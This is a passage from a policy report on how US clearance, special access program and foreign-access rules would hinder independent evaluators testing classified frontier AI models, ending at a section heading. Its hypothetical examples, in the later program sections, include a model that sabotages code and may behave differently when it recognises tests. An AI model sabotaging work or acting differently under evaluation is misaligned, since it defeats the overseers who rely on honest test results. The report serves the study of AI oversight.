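An organisation can hold a facility clearance without permission to store classified material if its staff do all their classified work at the government's site, so it doesn't have to build a vault. The government pays for the background investigations, but the organisation pays for its security officer, training and record-keeping. Those costs are harder for an evaluator with 30 staff to meet than for a company that can spread them across thousands of cleared employees.

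Some universities forbid classified research on campus, partly to protect students' and professors' freedom to publish. Some do the work in separate institutions instead, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which is away from the main campus. A professor at a university without such a laboratory might have to join someone else's project.

Part 117 also lets a cleared contractor hire a person as a consultant and treat her as an employee for security purposes. A METR researcher could then test a classified model even if METR itself had no facility clearance. But she would be working for the contractor and couldn't discuss the results with her usual colleagues, so METR would gain no evidence it could use.

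DCSA wants to clear organisations faster. Its June 2026 plan sets targets of vetting 90% of facility clearance cases within 14 days of receiving the package and the rest within 30 (DCSA, 2026). These targets cover foreign-ownership vetting, but the agency allows an average of 45 more days to put any required protections in place. They exclude the time needed to find a sponsor and prepare the package.

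### What sponsorship does to independence

The agency that runs a classified model is the most likely to sponsor its evaluators for clearance, because it can most easily certify that the work is necessary. But a bad result would also embarrass that agency. A cleared developer could instead bring in an evaluator as a subcontractor, but the evaluator would then depend on the company whose model she was testing.

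CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would be further from both. But it has no permanent leader, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that this arrangement might lead to altered or muted findings. If the White House had taken control of a model, an evaluator sponsored by CAISSI would have little distance from the White House.

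A sponsor that disliked a researcher's report could cut off her access by letting the contract end, without challenging her clearance. She would lose access because she no longer had classified work to do, and DCSA could end her employer's facility clearance for lack of need. She could usually use her eligibility again within two years, but only if someone else sponsored her. Since no official would have made a finding against her, she would have nothing to appeal. An evaluator who understood this might soften a report without being asked.

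Developers already have similar power over evaluators, but an evaluator that loses access at one company can still work with that company's competitors or test public models. For classified models, every possible sponsor would be part of the same government or under contract to it.

Sponsors don't always agree with each other, though, so an evaluator with two sponsors has some protection and could be blunter than an evaluator with one. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government on technical problems since about 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew the contract that supported it, but the group survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, gave it a new one.

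The agency in charge may also want an accurate evaluation. A commander who relies on a model to write military software has a strong reason to find out whether it sabotages code, and therefore to hire good evaluators and let them speak frankly in private. The commander has little reason to publish the findings, because publication would provide no extra information and might be embarrassing.

### Processing times and the backlog

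Official figures for clearance times vary a lot, depending on whose cases they cover and whether they leave out the slowest. For contractors, the newest figures come from a DCSA presentation that ClearanceJobs reported after the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from April to June. An initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days, and adjudication was again the longest stage, at 117 days.

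The averages used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Calculated that way, they were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last three months of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The rise since then therefore doesn't prove that the process has slowed. Government-wide figures are even lower.

| Cases covered | Period | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
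|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases | Reported after April–June 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | April–June 2026 (projected) | 146 days | 82 days | Performance Accountability Council |
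| Government-wide goal | | 75 days | 40 days | Performance Accountability Council |

The government-wide rows use broader categories, "high risk" and "moderate risk", which include Top Secret and Secret cases, and they cover a very large number of military recruits. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that this makes the averages very different from those for contractors, and that a single average is little guide to an applicant's own likely wait. An evaluator should expect a wait closer to 243 days than 146, perhaps longer if she has lived in several countries.

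Security clearance processing got faster in 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances grew longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases government-wide took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114 at the time, according to a GAO report that Homeland Security News Wire cites.

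The backlog has also started to grow again. ClearanceJobs reports that it peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018 and had fallen to about 100,000 by January 2026. The council's progress report puts it at 121,000 for April to June. But a companion document, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter and attributes the increase to follow-up work on continuous-vetting alerts and a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

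Neither document explains the difference of about 31,000 cases. One also reports that high-risk investigations took 67 days, while the other reports 60. These discrepancies fit GAO's longstanding complaint that official data on clearance times are too unreliable for proper oversight. The trends are clearer than the exact figures. Waits for government-wide cases have fallen, while the queue has grown since January.

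### Clearance times against model releases

A clearance takes far longer than the 30 days of early access that developers can give the government under Executive Order 14409. Adjudication alone takes more than four times that long. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that a further phase for trusted partners typically comes before public release, so the full delay can be longer than 30 days. Even if the two phases together lasted 60 days, an average Top Secret case that began on the first day would finish six months after they ended.

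Evaluators might need clearances even for an unclassified model in this programme, because the government's cyber benchmark is secret. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), early access comes with protections against insider risk. These could give officials a reason to insist on vetting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished its testing framework in August but kept it secret. An evaluator might therefore not learn that she needs a clearance until it is too late to get one.

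AI companies also release new models much faster than researchers can get clearances. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Three weeks later it launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. A researcher who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Mythos 5.1 came out would receive it in early May 2027 if she waited the average time of about eight months.

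The comparison makes the clearance system look slightly worse than it is. A clearance lasts beyond one model, so the researcher could test later models if their custodians gave her access. Agencies may also keep using a model long after its developer has replaced it, so a late test could still find a fault in their copy. The delay does the most harm to evaluation organisations that are just starting classified work or that keep hiring new people.

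### How many evaluators would have clearances

The share of an evaluator's staff who would have clearances at any time can be calculated from λ, the rate at which people leave each year, and T, the wait for a clearance in years. The calculation assumes that the organisation stays the same size by replacing everyone who leaves, and that it submits each recruit's application on their first day.

If a clearance takes T years, the staff who hold one today were already employed T years ago, and everyone hired since is still waiting. If people leave at a constant rate λ, however long they have been in the job, their length of stay follows an exponential distribution, and a fraction e^(−λT) of the staff from T years ago remains. If the total number of staff has not changed, e^(−λT) is also the share of today's staff who are cleared.

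If staff leave at a rate of 0.25 a year, they stay for four years on average. With a clearance wait of eight months, or two-thirds of a year, the share of staff who hold clearances is e^(−0.25 × 0.667), or about 85%. An evaluator with 40 staff would have about 34 people with clearances and six waiting.

Growth makes the problem worse because it raises the proportion of recent recruits. If staff numbers grow at a continuous rate g, the organisation's size a time T ago was e^(−gT) times its current size, and the cleared share becomes e^(−(λ+g)T). If staff numbers double every year, g is about 0.69 and the share falls to about 53%, so only 21 of the 40 could work on classified models.

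| Wait for a clearance | Cleared share, constant size | Cleared share, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 92% |
| 6.5 months (average for Secret) | 87% | 60% |
| 8 months (average for Top Secret) | 85% | 53% |
| 12 months | 78% | 39% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every applicant succeeds, that a sponsor will support every member of staff, and that people without clearances are no more likely to quit. Under Part 117, contractors are to request as few clearances as the work allows. Some staff would also be ineligible, most often because they are not US citizens. If only 70% of staff could ever get a clearance and the evaluator kept employing the rest, the Top Secret shares would fall to 59% if the evaluator stayed the same size and 37% if it doubled in size every year.

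The formula is pessimistic in assuming that every recruit arrives without a clearance. It also describes an organisation that has been applying for clearances for longer than T. If a government classified a model tomorrow and an evaluator with no cleared staff applied for everyone at once, the share would be zero for eight months and then jump to 85%.

Even an 85% clearance rate could leave gaps in a specialised team. If a white-box test needs five particular people, and each independently has an 85% chance of having a clearance, all five would be cleared only 43% of the time. For the organisation that doubles every year, the figure is 4%. It could replace some of them with other cleared staff, but only one person may know how to read a certain kind of activation.

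### Ways to shorten the wait

The government could remove much of this delay by speeding up evaluators' cases, most obviously through interim clearance. If interim clearance took a month, even a rapidly growing evaluator would have 92% of its staff ready for work (see table).

The government already lets many people start work before their vetting is complete. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers don't have to wait for a final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. According to its progress report, preliminary decisions take less than 25 days on average. But permission to start work doesn't necessarily include access to classified information. A new employee could do unclassified work for months while her clearance was pending, but that would be little help to an evaluator hired only to test a classified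 model.

A president can grant interim access to people he wants in place quickly. In January 2025 Trump authorised up to six months' access to Top Secret and compartmented intelligence for new officials whose investigations were unfinished. An article in Homeland Security News Wire describes such access as necessary but dangerous, and cites an MS Now report that one White House aide worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process. Investigations find risks that the president and the applicant's employer may not know about. They are especially important for evaluators with white-box access, because a spy among them might steal the model. An agency could reasonably accept interim clearance for black-box tests and require a full investigation before giving anyone access to the weights.

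Priority processing would avoid that risk by moving evaluators to the front of the queue without skipping any checks. This would hardly delay other applicants, since DCSA conducted about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs, and a hundred evaluators would have added less than 0.1%. The agency also hopes to save time with AI. One official described using it to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). However, DCSA promises that people will make every final decision about trust. If those decisions remain slow, much of the 126-day adjudication stage would remain even with faster record checks.

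An evaluator could also hire people who already have clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted person's status to a new organisation within the Pentagon's system takes up to two days. Evaluators would then face a shortage of people with both a clearance and the skill to test frontier models, and would have to compete for them with defence contractors and the AI companies.

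Another possibility is to vet people before there is any classified contract. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers wider access to the government's vetting programmes to protect companies from insiders. The government could extend this access to evaluators, which might get the slowest checks done early. A sponsor would still have to request the clearance, so faster vetting would not help an evaluator whom no agency wanted to hire.

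### Refusal and revocation

A contractor's employee who faces refusal of a clearance gets a written statement of the reasons. She can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and appeal if she loses. This process protects her against mistakes, such as being linked to a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It protects her much less against an official who gives a plausible reason to hide a bad one, because American courts rarely examine the reasons behind the decision.

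The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. The Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, and he then lost his job. The Court ruled five to three that the federal board that hears employees' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether someone might betray secrets is a job for the executive. The board could still check the procedure. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* lists the minimum procedure as notice of the reasons, a chance to see the evidence and reply, a written decision, and an appeal through the clearance system.

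Later courts have applied *Egan* to claims of retaliation too. On 23 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a man who said that the Department of Homeland Security had delayed his clearance because he had earlier complained about disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the court held that *Egan* does not remove judges' jurisdiction over such cases but still defeated his claim. A judge would have had to scrutinise the executive's security decisions to decide why the clearance was late.

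Delay would be an easy way to punish an evaluator. If she published an unclassified article criticising the government's model while her application was pending, an official who resented it could leave the application untouched for four months. The average wait is 243 days, so nobody would find that strange, and the official would never have to write down a reason. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the appeals court for the District of Columbia left room for a claim against employees who knowingly pass false information to security officials. But she would need evidence of the lie, which a delay alone would not provide.

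Presidents can also revoke clearances directly. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to revoke the clearances of a group of named people, including Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

A second order, on 9 April, dealt with a situation closer to that of an outside evaluator. It targeted Chris Krebs, who had run the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until Trump dismissed him in 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election. Trump told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

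SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it did not expect their suspension to affect its business significantly. An evaluator whose main work was testing classified models could not withstand a similar suspension. If one of its researchers gave an interview that angered a president, all of her colleagues could lose access, even though nobody had accused them of anything. The organisation would therefore have a strong reason to keep its staff quiet, even about unclassified subjects.

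Zaid sued and initially won. On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his clearance, calling the revocation "retribution", as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) reported. Ali found that Zaid was likely to succeed on claims that the government had punished his speech and denied him fair procedure, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*.

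The ruling need not conflict with *Egan*. The Navy had examined Egan's own record and judged him a risk, whereas the White House revoked a whole list of people's clearances at once. But this distinction also limits what Zaid won. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the government said it would obey the order but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke his clearance again. An agency that followed the normal steps would have a stronger legal case, whatever prompted it to review his file.

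The government appealed, arguing in February 2026 that the constitution leaves decisions about access to sensitive information to the executive (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, 2026). The appeals court for the District of Columbia heard the case on 14 May. That day, a government lawyer told the court that judges cannot review a president's revocation of a clearance for any reason, including race or religion (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). In June, the Knight Institute, a free-speech group that supports Zaid, still listed the case as awaiting a decision.

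If the court accepts that argument, an evaluator whom a president punished for her published work would have no remedy from judges in Washington unless the Supreme Court stepped in. If Zaid wins, she would have a good case against an order that named her, but a much weaker one if an adjudicator reopened her file a month after her article appeared, followed the correct procedure, and concluded that she had too many foreign contacts.

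## Need-to-know and special access programs

A researcher with a Top Secret clearance must still show need-to-know before she can see a classified model. If the model belongs to a special access program (SAP), she must also be on that program's access list. The officials who decide whether to give her access may be the ones whose work she wants to test.

### Who decides need-to-know

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires specific classified information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An evaluator could therefore test a classified model only if an agency wanted the test.

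The word "specific" also limits what a hired evaluator can see. An evaluator hired to measure how well a model hacks needs its answers to hacking tasks. If she also wants its training records to find out why it sabotages code, the official in charge can reply that the agency did not hire her to explain the model's behavior.

For ordinary classified information, need-to-know decisions can be quick and informal. An official who trusts an evaluator's judgement might show her the records the same day. But an official who expects an embarrassing result can refuse her on security grounds, because a secret is always safer when fewer people know it.

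### Compartmented intelligence and special access programs

Two systems restrict access beyond the clearance itself. The first covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that could reveal how the government obtained or analysed it. The director of national intelligence oversees the rules for SCI. It is divided into compartments, so an analyst who may read reports based on satellite pictures might not be allowed to read intercepted messages.

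A SAP usually protects a project or a capability, such as a stealth aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) describes it as a classified program with security measures beyond those for ordinary classified information. It divides the Pentagon's SAPs into intelligence programs, acquisition programs, and operations and support programs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program and Protection of Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)* (2016) treats SCI and SAPs as separate categories, and each has its own security manual.

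Under Executive Order 13526, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security can create a SAP without the president's authorisation. The commerce secretary is not on the list, so the department that runs CAISI would need that authorisation to create a SAP for a model.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) controls and special access programs (SAPs) would obstruct an evaluator in different ways. If the NSA used a commercial model to summarise intercepted messages, the messages would be SCI but the model might not be. She could test the same model on invented messages, though she would miss any fault that appeared only with real ones. If the Air Force put the model itself in a SAP, she would have no access to it and couldn't test it even on invented messages.

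### How a special access program works

The Pentagon's rules are the most detailed public description of a special access program. They date from 2024 and 2025, and *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list on the website of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), showed no changes to the security manual as of July 2026.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows a special access program (SAP) when a law requires one, or when the threat to certain information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough. An official could easily argue that the weights of a model that is good at hacking meet the second condition.

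The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out how officials create a special access program (SAP). SAPs are organized in a hierarchy of broad "umbrellas", compartments and sub-compartments. An office that wants to protect a new secret has 45 days to submit a plan, which must explain why ordinary security would fail and when the special protection should end. The proposal lapses if officials don't decide within 210 days, unless they get a waiver. A program for anything "new and novel" needs the deputy secretary of defense's approval, but officials are supposed to fit new secrets into existing programs where they can.

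Once the program exists, an evaluator would join it in these steps:

1. Someone already in the program nominates her and explains why she needs access. She can't nominate herself. If she works for a contractor, its contract must authorise access to the SAP.
2. She fills in a questionnaire about possible security problems. An official checks her answers and her clearance.
3. The program's security officer checks her need-to-know. If her questionnaire revealed a problem, the government manager in charge of the program checks it instead.
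4. A government employee called the access approval authority accepts or rejects her.
5. She signs an agreement and attends a briefing on what is secret and how to protect it. This is the read-in.
6. Security staff add her to the program's access records. Some programs have a fixed number of places, called billets, so she may have to wait for one.

An outside evaluator must normally be a US citizen with a final clearance, so an interim clearance would rarely be enough. She must also accept that she may be selected at random for a polygraph test, and she loses her access immediately if she refuses to take one.

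The policy requires a new member to contribute to the program's "execution or oversight". An evaluator could reasonably argue that testing a model is oversight. But the policy also limits access to the minimum number of people necessary, so a manager who already has testers could say that the evaluator isn't needed.

A program manager's power over access depends on the kind of special access program (SAP). The Pentagon intends "Joint Force Integration" SAPs to be shared more widely across the armed forces. It shares much less from "Strategic Enabler" SAPs, which protect capabilities for competition with rival powers. A model built for cyber attacks might well belong in a Strategic Enabler SAP, where the access approval authority can be the program's own manager. The manager could then decide whether to admit the person who would evaluate the model.

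The Department of Defense's instruction also directs approvers for Strategic Enabler SAPs to disregard whether a candidate could help separate programs collaborate. This removes one of the best arguments for admitting an evaluator who wants to compare models. Admission to one of these programs also doesn't make it easier to join another, whereas Joint Force Integration SAPs can accept each other's vetting.

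The manager doesn't always decide who gets access. The director of the Pentagon's central office for SAPs can normally approve access to any of them. That director or the deputy secretary also decides on candidates from other departments, so a CAISI tester might get a more detached decision than a METR researcher working under a Pentagon contract. But someone inside the program would still have to nominate the tester.

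If the approver rejects an evaluator, the person who nominated her can resubmit the nomination with a stronger justification. The manual also provides for a "letter of compelling need", which can excuse a candidate from some requirements, such as a final clearance, if nobody else has the skills. Few people can interpret a model's internal activity, so some evaluators would have a good case for one.

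Officials can suspend someone's access over a security concern, but they must give brief written reasons, and the person can reply and ask for reconsideration. More often, people no longer need access, so they attend a debriefing and leave the program. Anyone away for more than 180 days normally has to leave too, so an evaluator could lose her place during a long parental leave. People who leave are still bound by the agreement they signed, which requires them to get a review before publishing anything about the program.

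### What Congress learns

An evaluator can request access to a special access program (SAP) only if she knows it exists. The Department of Defense distinguishes three types of SAP by how widely officials may share knowledge of them.

| Type | What outsiders may know | Who on the defence committees of Congress may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That the program exists, but not its secret details | All members and a few staff |
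| Unacknowledged | Nothing, not even that it exists | All members and a few staff |
| Waived | Nothing, not even that it exists | The chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff directors and one security manager |

METR could write to the Pentagon and offer to test a model in an acknowledged program, but it would have to wait for an invitation to test one in an unacknowledged or waived program. If METR made a general offer to test military models, an official who declined it could not reveal that the offer was relevant to a secret model.

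The main law on telling Congress about SAPs, 10 U.S.C. 119, requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees an annual report on its SAPs, including their budgets. The Pentagon must also notify the committees of a new program and wait 30 days before starting it. The instruction applies this wait to new umbrellas. Officials who put a model under an existing umbrella would still have to notify the committees, but the instruction sets no waiting period for that.

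The secretary of defense can waive part of the reporting on a program if he decides that including it would harm national security. The program then becomes a waived SAP, and he gives the omitted information only to the most senior committee members. The other members could vote on a law about military AI without knowing that a model in a waived program had failed a test.

Even with full reporting, a committee could learn a model's cost and purpose without learning that it had sabotaged code, unless someone asked. The committees can request more material, and the Pentagon can give GAO auditors access to specific projects. But members' personal staff can't have access, so very few people could read a technical report for members and tell them what to ask.

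The policy forbids contractors and consultants to give SAP material to Congress without approval from the director of the central SAP office, so an evaluator couldn't simply tell Congress what she found. She could report wrongdoing to an inspector general, but a manager who knows about a fault and judges it tolerable may not have broken any rule.

There is some evidence that officials have used SAPs to avoid scrutiny. Inside Defense, citing the newsletter *Secrecy News*, reports that the Pentagon has hidden programs to dodge oversight rules, and that James Woolsey often sought such secrecy when he was under secretary of the Navy in the late 1970s. It also attributes repeated multibillion-dollar failures to special access controls, including the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991. The A-12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because large military projects with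 ordinary security also fail. The Pentagon has since put SAPs under central committees that review each one every year.

### Three models in three programs

Separate programs would most harm work that involves more than one model. Suppose an evaluator has 20 cleared staff and three models to evaluate, each in its own SAP. Each program admits ten of the 20 and chooses them independently of the other two.

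Each person has a 1/2 chance of being in each program, and so a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of being in all three. On average, 20 × 1/8 = 2.5 people can compare all three models. A fourth program on the same terms would halve that average to 1.25. More generally, if N people each have a probability p of admission to each of k programs, an average of N × p^k people are in all of them.

Even with that average, there is about a 19% chance that no more than one person would be in all three programs, in which case nobody could check a comparison of the three models. The shortage would be worse for specialised work. If only four of the 20 people can interpret a model's internal activity, the average number who could do so for all three models is 0.5.

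Many results are hard to interpret without a comparison. For example, evaluators in one program might find that its model sabotages code in 3% of trials, while evaluators in another program find a rate of 0.5% for theirs. The first model may be more dangerous, or the two sets of tests may have differed in how easy they were to recognise as tests. Evaluators in only one program wouldn't know that the rates differed, but someone with access to both might find the reason in a day by running the same tasks on both models.

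Compartments would also slow warnings. If the three agencies had customised the same commercial model, a fault in one copy would probably be in the others. The evaluator who found it in program A could not tell a colleague who worked only in B, even if they shared an office. She could tell A's manager, who could pass a warning upwards. The Pentagon has a working group of SAP officials whose duties include sharing information and good practice between programs, so a warning could reach B. But that would depend on several officials recognising that a strange result in one model mattered to another.

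Her employer couldn't freely use the discovery either. Under the Department of Defense's manual, a contractor needs specific written permission from the contracting office and the program's manager before using SAP information in independent research. If the fault suggested a better test for commercial models, the evaluator would need that permission before using what she had learned to develop it.

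Peer review and replication would require admitting still more people to the program. A reviewer would have to see the transcripts to check the 3% figure, and a second organisation would need a contract as well as access to repeat the trials. The manager could use fewer of the program's places by choosing reviewers who were already in it. Those reviewers would know the model well, but they would also be the most likely to share the first team's assumptions or to have worked on the model themselves.

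The assumption of independent choices may be too pessimistic. One agency could admit the same people to all three programs. Under the Pentagon's rules, officials are also supposed to group similar secrets, so the three models might end up in one compartment and need only one admission. This is less likely if the Air Force, the NSA and the Energy Department each own one model, because no single office would decide admission to all three.

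### The security case

Compartments keep secrets from people who hold a clearance but don't need the information for their work. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and maintained computers for an intelligence unit. He read far more intelligence than his job required, posted classified documents in online chat groups, and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. Stricter enforcement of need-to-know would have limited what he could post.

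The more people a program has, the more likely a leak becomes. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the program's secrets in a given year, and the risks are independent, a program with 300 people has about a 26% chance of a leak that year, compared with about 3% for a program with 30. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but any small, constant risk gives the same pattern.

The argument for separate programs is stronger for a model's weights than for most military secrets, because someone who steals the weights needs only enough computers to run them, without the manufacturing that stolen aircraft drawings would require. An evaluator's findings can also be dangerous. A transcript showing exactly how to make a military model sabotage code would be valuable to an enemy, and separate programs would stop one disloyal evaluator from handing over such instructions for every model.

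But these dangers don't justify the same limits on every kind of access. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model on a government computer has little opportunity to copy its weights. A score on a public test reveals much less than a transcript of a successful attack. The risk to the weights is the strongest argument for secrecy, but it is a poor reason to withhold scores, which need the least protection.

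### A billet across all the programs

The government could restore some ability to compare across programs by giving a few evaluators access to all of them. This wouldn't require a new law. Each year the deputy secretary of defense approves a list of positions whose holders have access to all the Pentagon's SAPs, and officials can also group programs into portfolios so that a person gains access to the whole group at once. The Pentagon already makes special arrangements for auditors and inspectors who work across programs.

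The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could do some of the testing. It checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, decides which SAPs that buy equipment need its oversight, and has had a manual on testing AI-enabled systems since December 2024. Because the office is part of the Pentagon, its testers would not be outsiders if the Pentagon controlled the model. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half.

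In the example of 20 staff and three programs, cross-program billets would help a lot even if the number of places stayed the same. Each program in the table always has ten places, and only the people filling them change. The last column gives the chance that one spy, equally likely to be any of the 20, would be in all three programs.

| How the programs fill their places | People who can compare all three models | Chance that the spy is in all three |
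|---|---|---|
| Nobody may join more than two programs | 0 | 0% |
| Each program chooses independently | 2.5 on average | 12.5% |
| Five people join all three, and each program chooses its other five independently | 5.6 on average | 28% |
| The same ten people join all three | 10 | 50% |

In every row, the spy would be in 1.5 programs on average, because 20 people always fill 30 places. Cross-program billets don't increase the average number of programs that one spy could expose, but they do increase the chance that the spy betrays all three. A security officer has good reason to care more about that worst case than about the average.

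A billet would also need to let its holder run tests. If she could only read each program's reports, she would still be comparing results from different tasks and settings. She would need permission to bring the same tasks into all three programs and enough time with each model to run them.

Her report would then have very few readers, because only people in all three programs can read a document that contains secrets from A, B and C. A manager who belonged only to A could not read the full comparison, even though it described his own model. She could write a separate version for each manager, but A's version might have to leave out the results from B and C that made A's result alarming.

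Her position would also depend on the officials who approve the list each year. If her first report embarrassed the deputy secretary, he could leave her position off the next list. Two or three positions with different sponsors would be safer than one and would let the holders check each other's work.

Officials could reduce the security risk by dividing the secrets by type instead of by model. Each model's weights could stay in a separate compartment, while the test results for all of them went into a shared one. An evaluator in the shared compartment could compare the scores and warn about a common fault without being able to steal any model's weights. This would fit the Pentagon's policy of grouping similar information. But white-box comparisons would still require someone to have access to the internals of all three models.

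## Foreign evaluators, foreign staff and foreign funding

The US government gives security clearances only to American citizens, with rare exceptions. This would exclude most staff at a London-based evaluator and some staff at an American one. Other rules limit which classified documents foreigners may read and when the government may clear an organisation with foreign owners or funders.

The government can also keep foreigners away from a model without classifying it. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar them from two of Anthropic's models, and the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested both before their release, lost access.

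### Citizenship and the Limited Access Authorization

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, restricts clearances to US citizens. Naturalised and dual citizens qualify, though adjudicators look at their ties abroad. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the United States.

Agencies can make a narrow exception called a Limited Access Authorization. Part 117, the federal rule for contractors, reserves it for rare cases in which a foreigner has unusual skills that are urgently needed for a particular government contract. The holder can see only information that the United States would release to her country, and investigators must be able to check her last ten years. Access goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence and Restricted Data.

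Suppose an American nonprofit employs a British researcher who is one of the few people able to interpret a model's activations. An agency might get her an authorisation to test the model if it were Secret and officials were willing to share the information with Britain. It couldn't do so if the model were Top Secret or contained intelligence information. A Chinese colleague with the same skill would have almost no chance, because the United States releases hardly any classified information to China.

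Staff at a London-based evaluator would normally rely on British clearances. Under a 1961 security agreement, Britain and the United States protect each other's secrets, and American officials can accept a British assurance that someone is trustworthy. But the evaluator would need Britain to sponsor its staff and the United States to release the information, so either government could stop the test. The UK AI Security Institute would have less trouble getting British sponsorship because it is part of the British government.

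### NOFORN and "releasable to" markings

A British clearance would not give a foreign evaluator access to a document marked NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". American agencies use this marking mainly on intelligence. It bars foreign governments, organisations and individuals from seeing the information unless the agency that produced it agrees to an exception.

The opposite marking, REL TO, lists the countries that may receive a document. "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR" means officials have approved the document for release to Britain. A British reader still needs a clearance and need-to-know, and a German researcher at a London evaluator would generally need separate permission. If a classified document has neither marking, officials must still approve any release abroad.

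When an author combines documents, only countries approved to receive every one of them can read the result. Suppose an evaluator compares three models. Officials have approved release of model A's results to Australia, Britain and Canada, and of model B's results to Britain and Canada. Model C's results are NOFORN. Britain and Canada could read a comparison of A and B, but adding one paragraph about C would make the whole document NOFORN. Each paragraph keeps its own marking, so an official could remove the paragraph about C and send the rest to Britain.

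The British institute could design a test and give it to its American counterpart, but if officials marked the result NOFORN, the institute could not read it. Similarly, a US nonprofit's American staff could not discuss a NOFORN finding with a British colleague who had written the test, so she couldn't tell them whether a strange score came from the model or from an error in her code.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

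Before the government clears an organisation, it checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It looks for a foreign interest with the power, used or unused, to affect the organisation's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work.

The organisation reports its foreign ties on a standard form. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but the form also covers foreign directors, debts, contracts and income. The organisation must report a foreign source that provides at least 5% of its income, or foreign sources that together provide at least 30%.

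Suppose a US nonprofit has an income of $20 million. A $1.2 million gift from a Swiss foundation would exceed the 5% threshold for a single foreign source. Five foreign donors giving $800,000 each would exceed neither that threshold nor the one for combined foreign income, but eight would bring the total to 32%, and the nonprofit would have to report them. It would also have to report a contract to develop tests for the British institute, because that is a contract with a foreign government.

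A reportable foreign tie leads to a review, not an automatic refusal. DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, considers which country is involved, how much influence it has and how sensitive the work is. The nonprofit might satisfy the agency by keeping a foreign director away from classified matters. A foreign donor's influence is harder to limit, because the donor can threaten to stop giving without having any formal power. An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies to protect its independence may depend more on foundations, so a foreign foundation could provide much of its budget.

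A London-based evaluator cannot get a US facility clearance, because a cleared organisation must exist under American law, but it could set up an American subsidiary to seek one. The usual arrangement for a foreign-owned company is a special security agreement, which lets the parent be represented on the board while cleared Americans control access to classified information. A stricter arrangement, a proxy agreement, transfers nearly all of the parent's voting rights to cleared US citizens. Under either agreement, the parent couldn't read the subsidiary's classified reports unless the US government separately decided to release them.

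FOCI review would not apply to the British institute if it dealt directly with the US government, but it would apply to an American organisation that the institute funded.

### The June 2026 export controls

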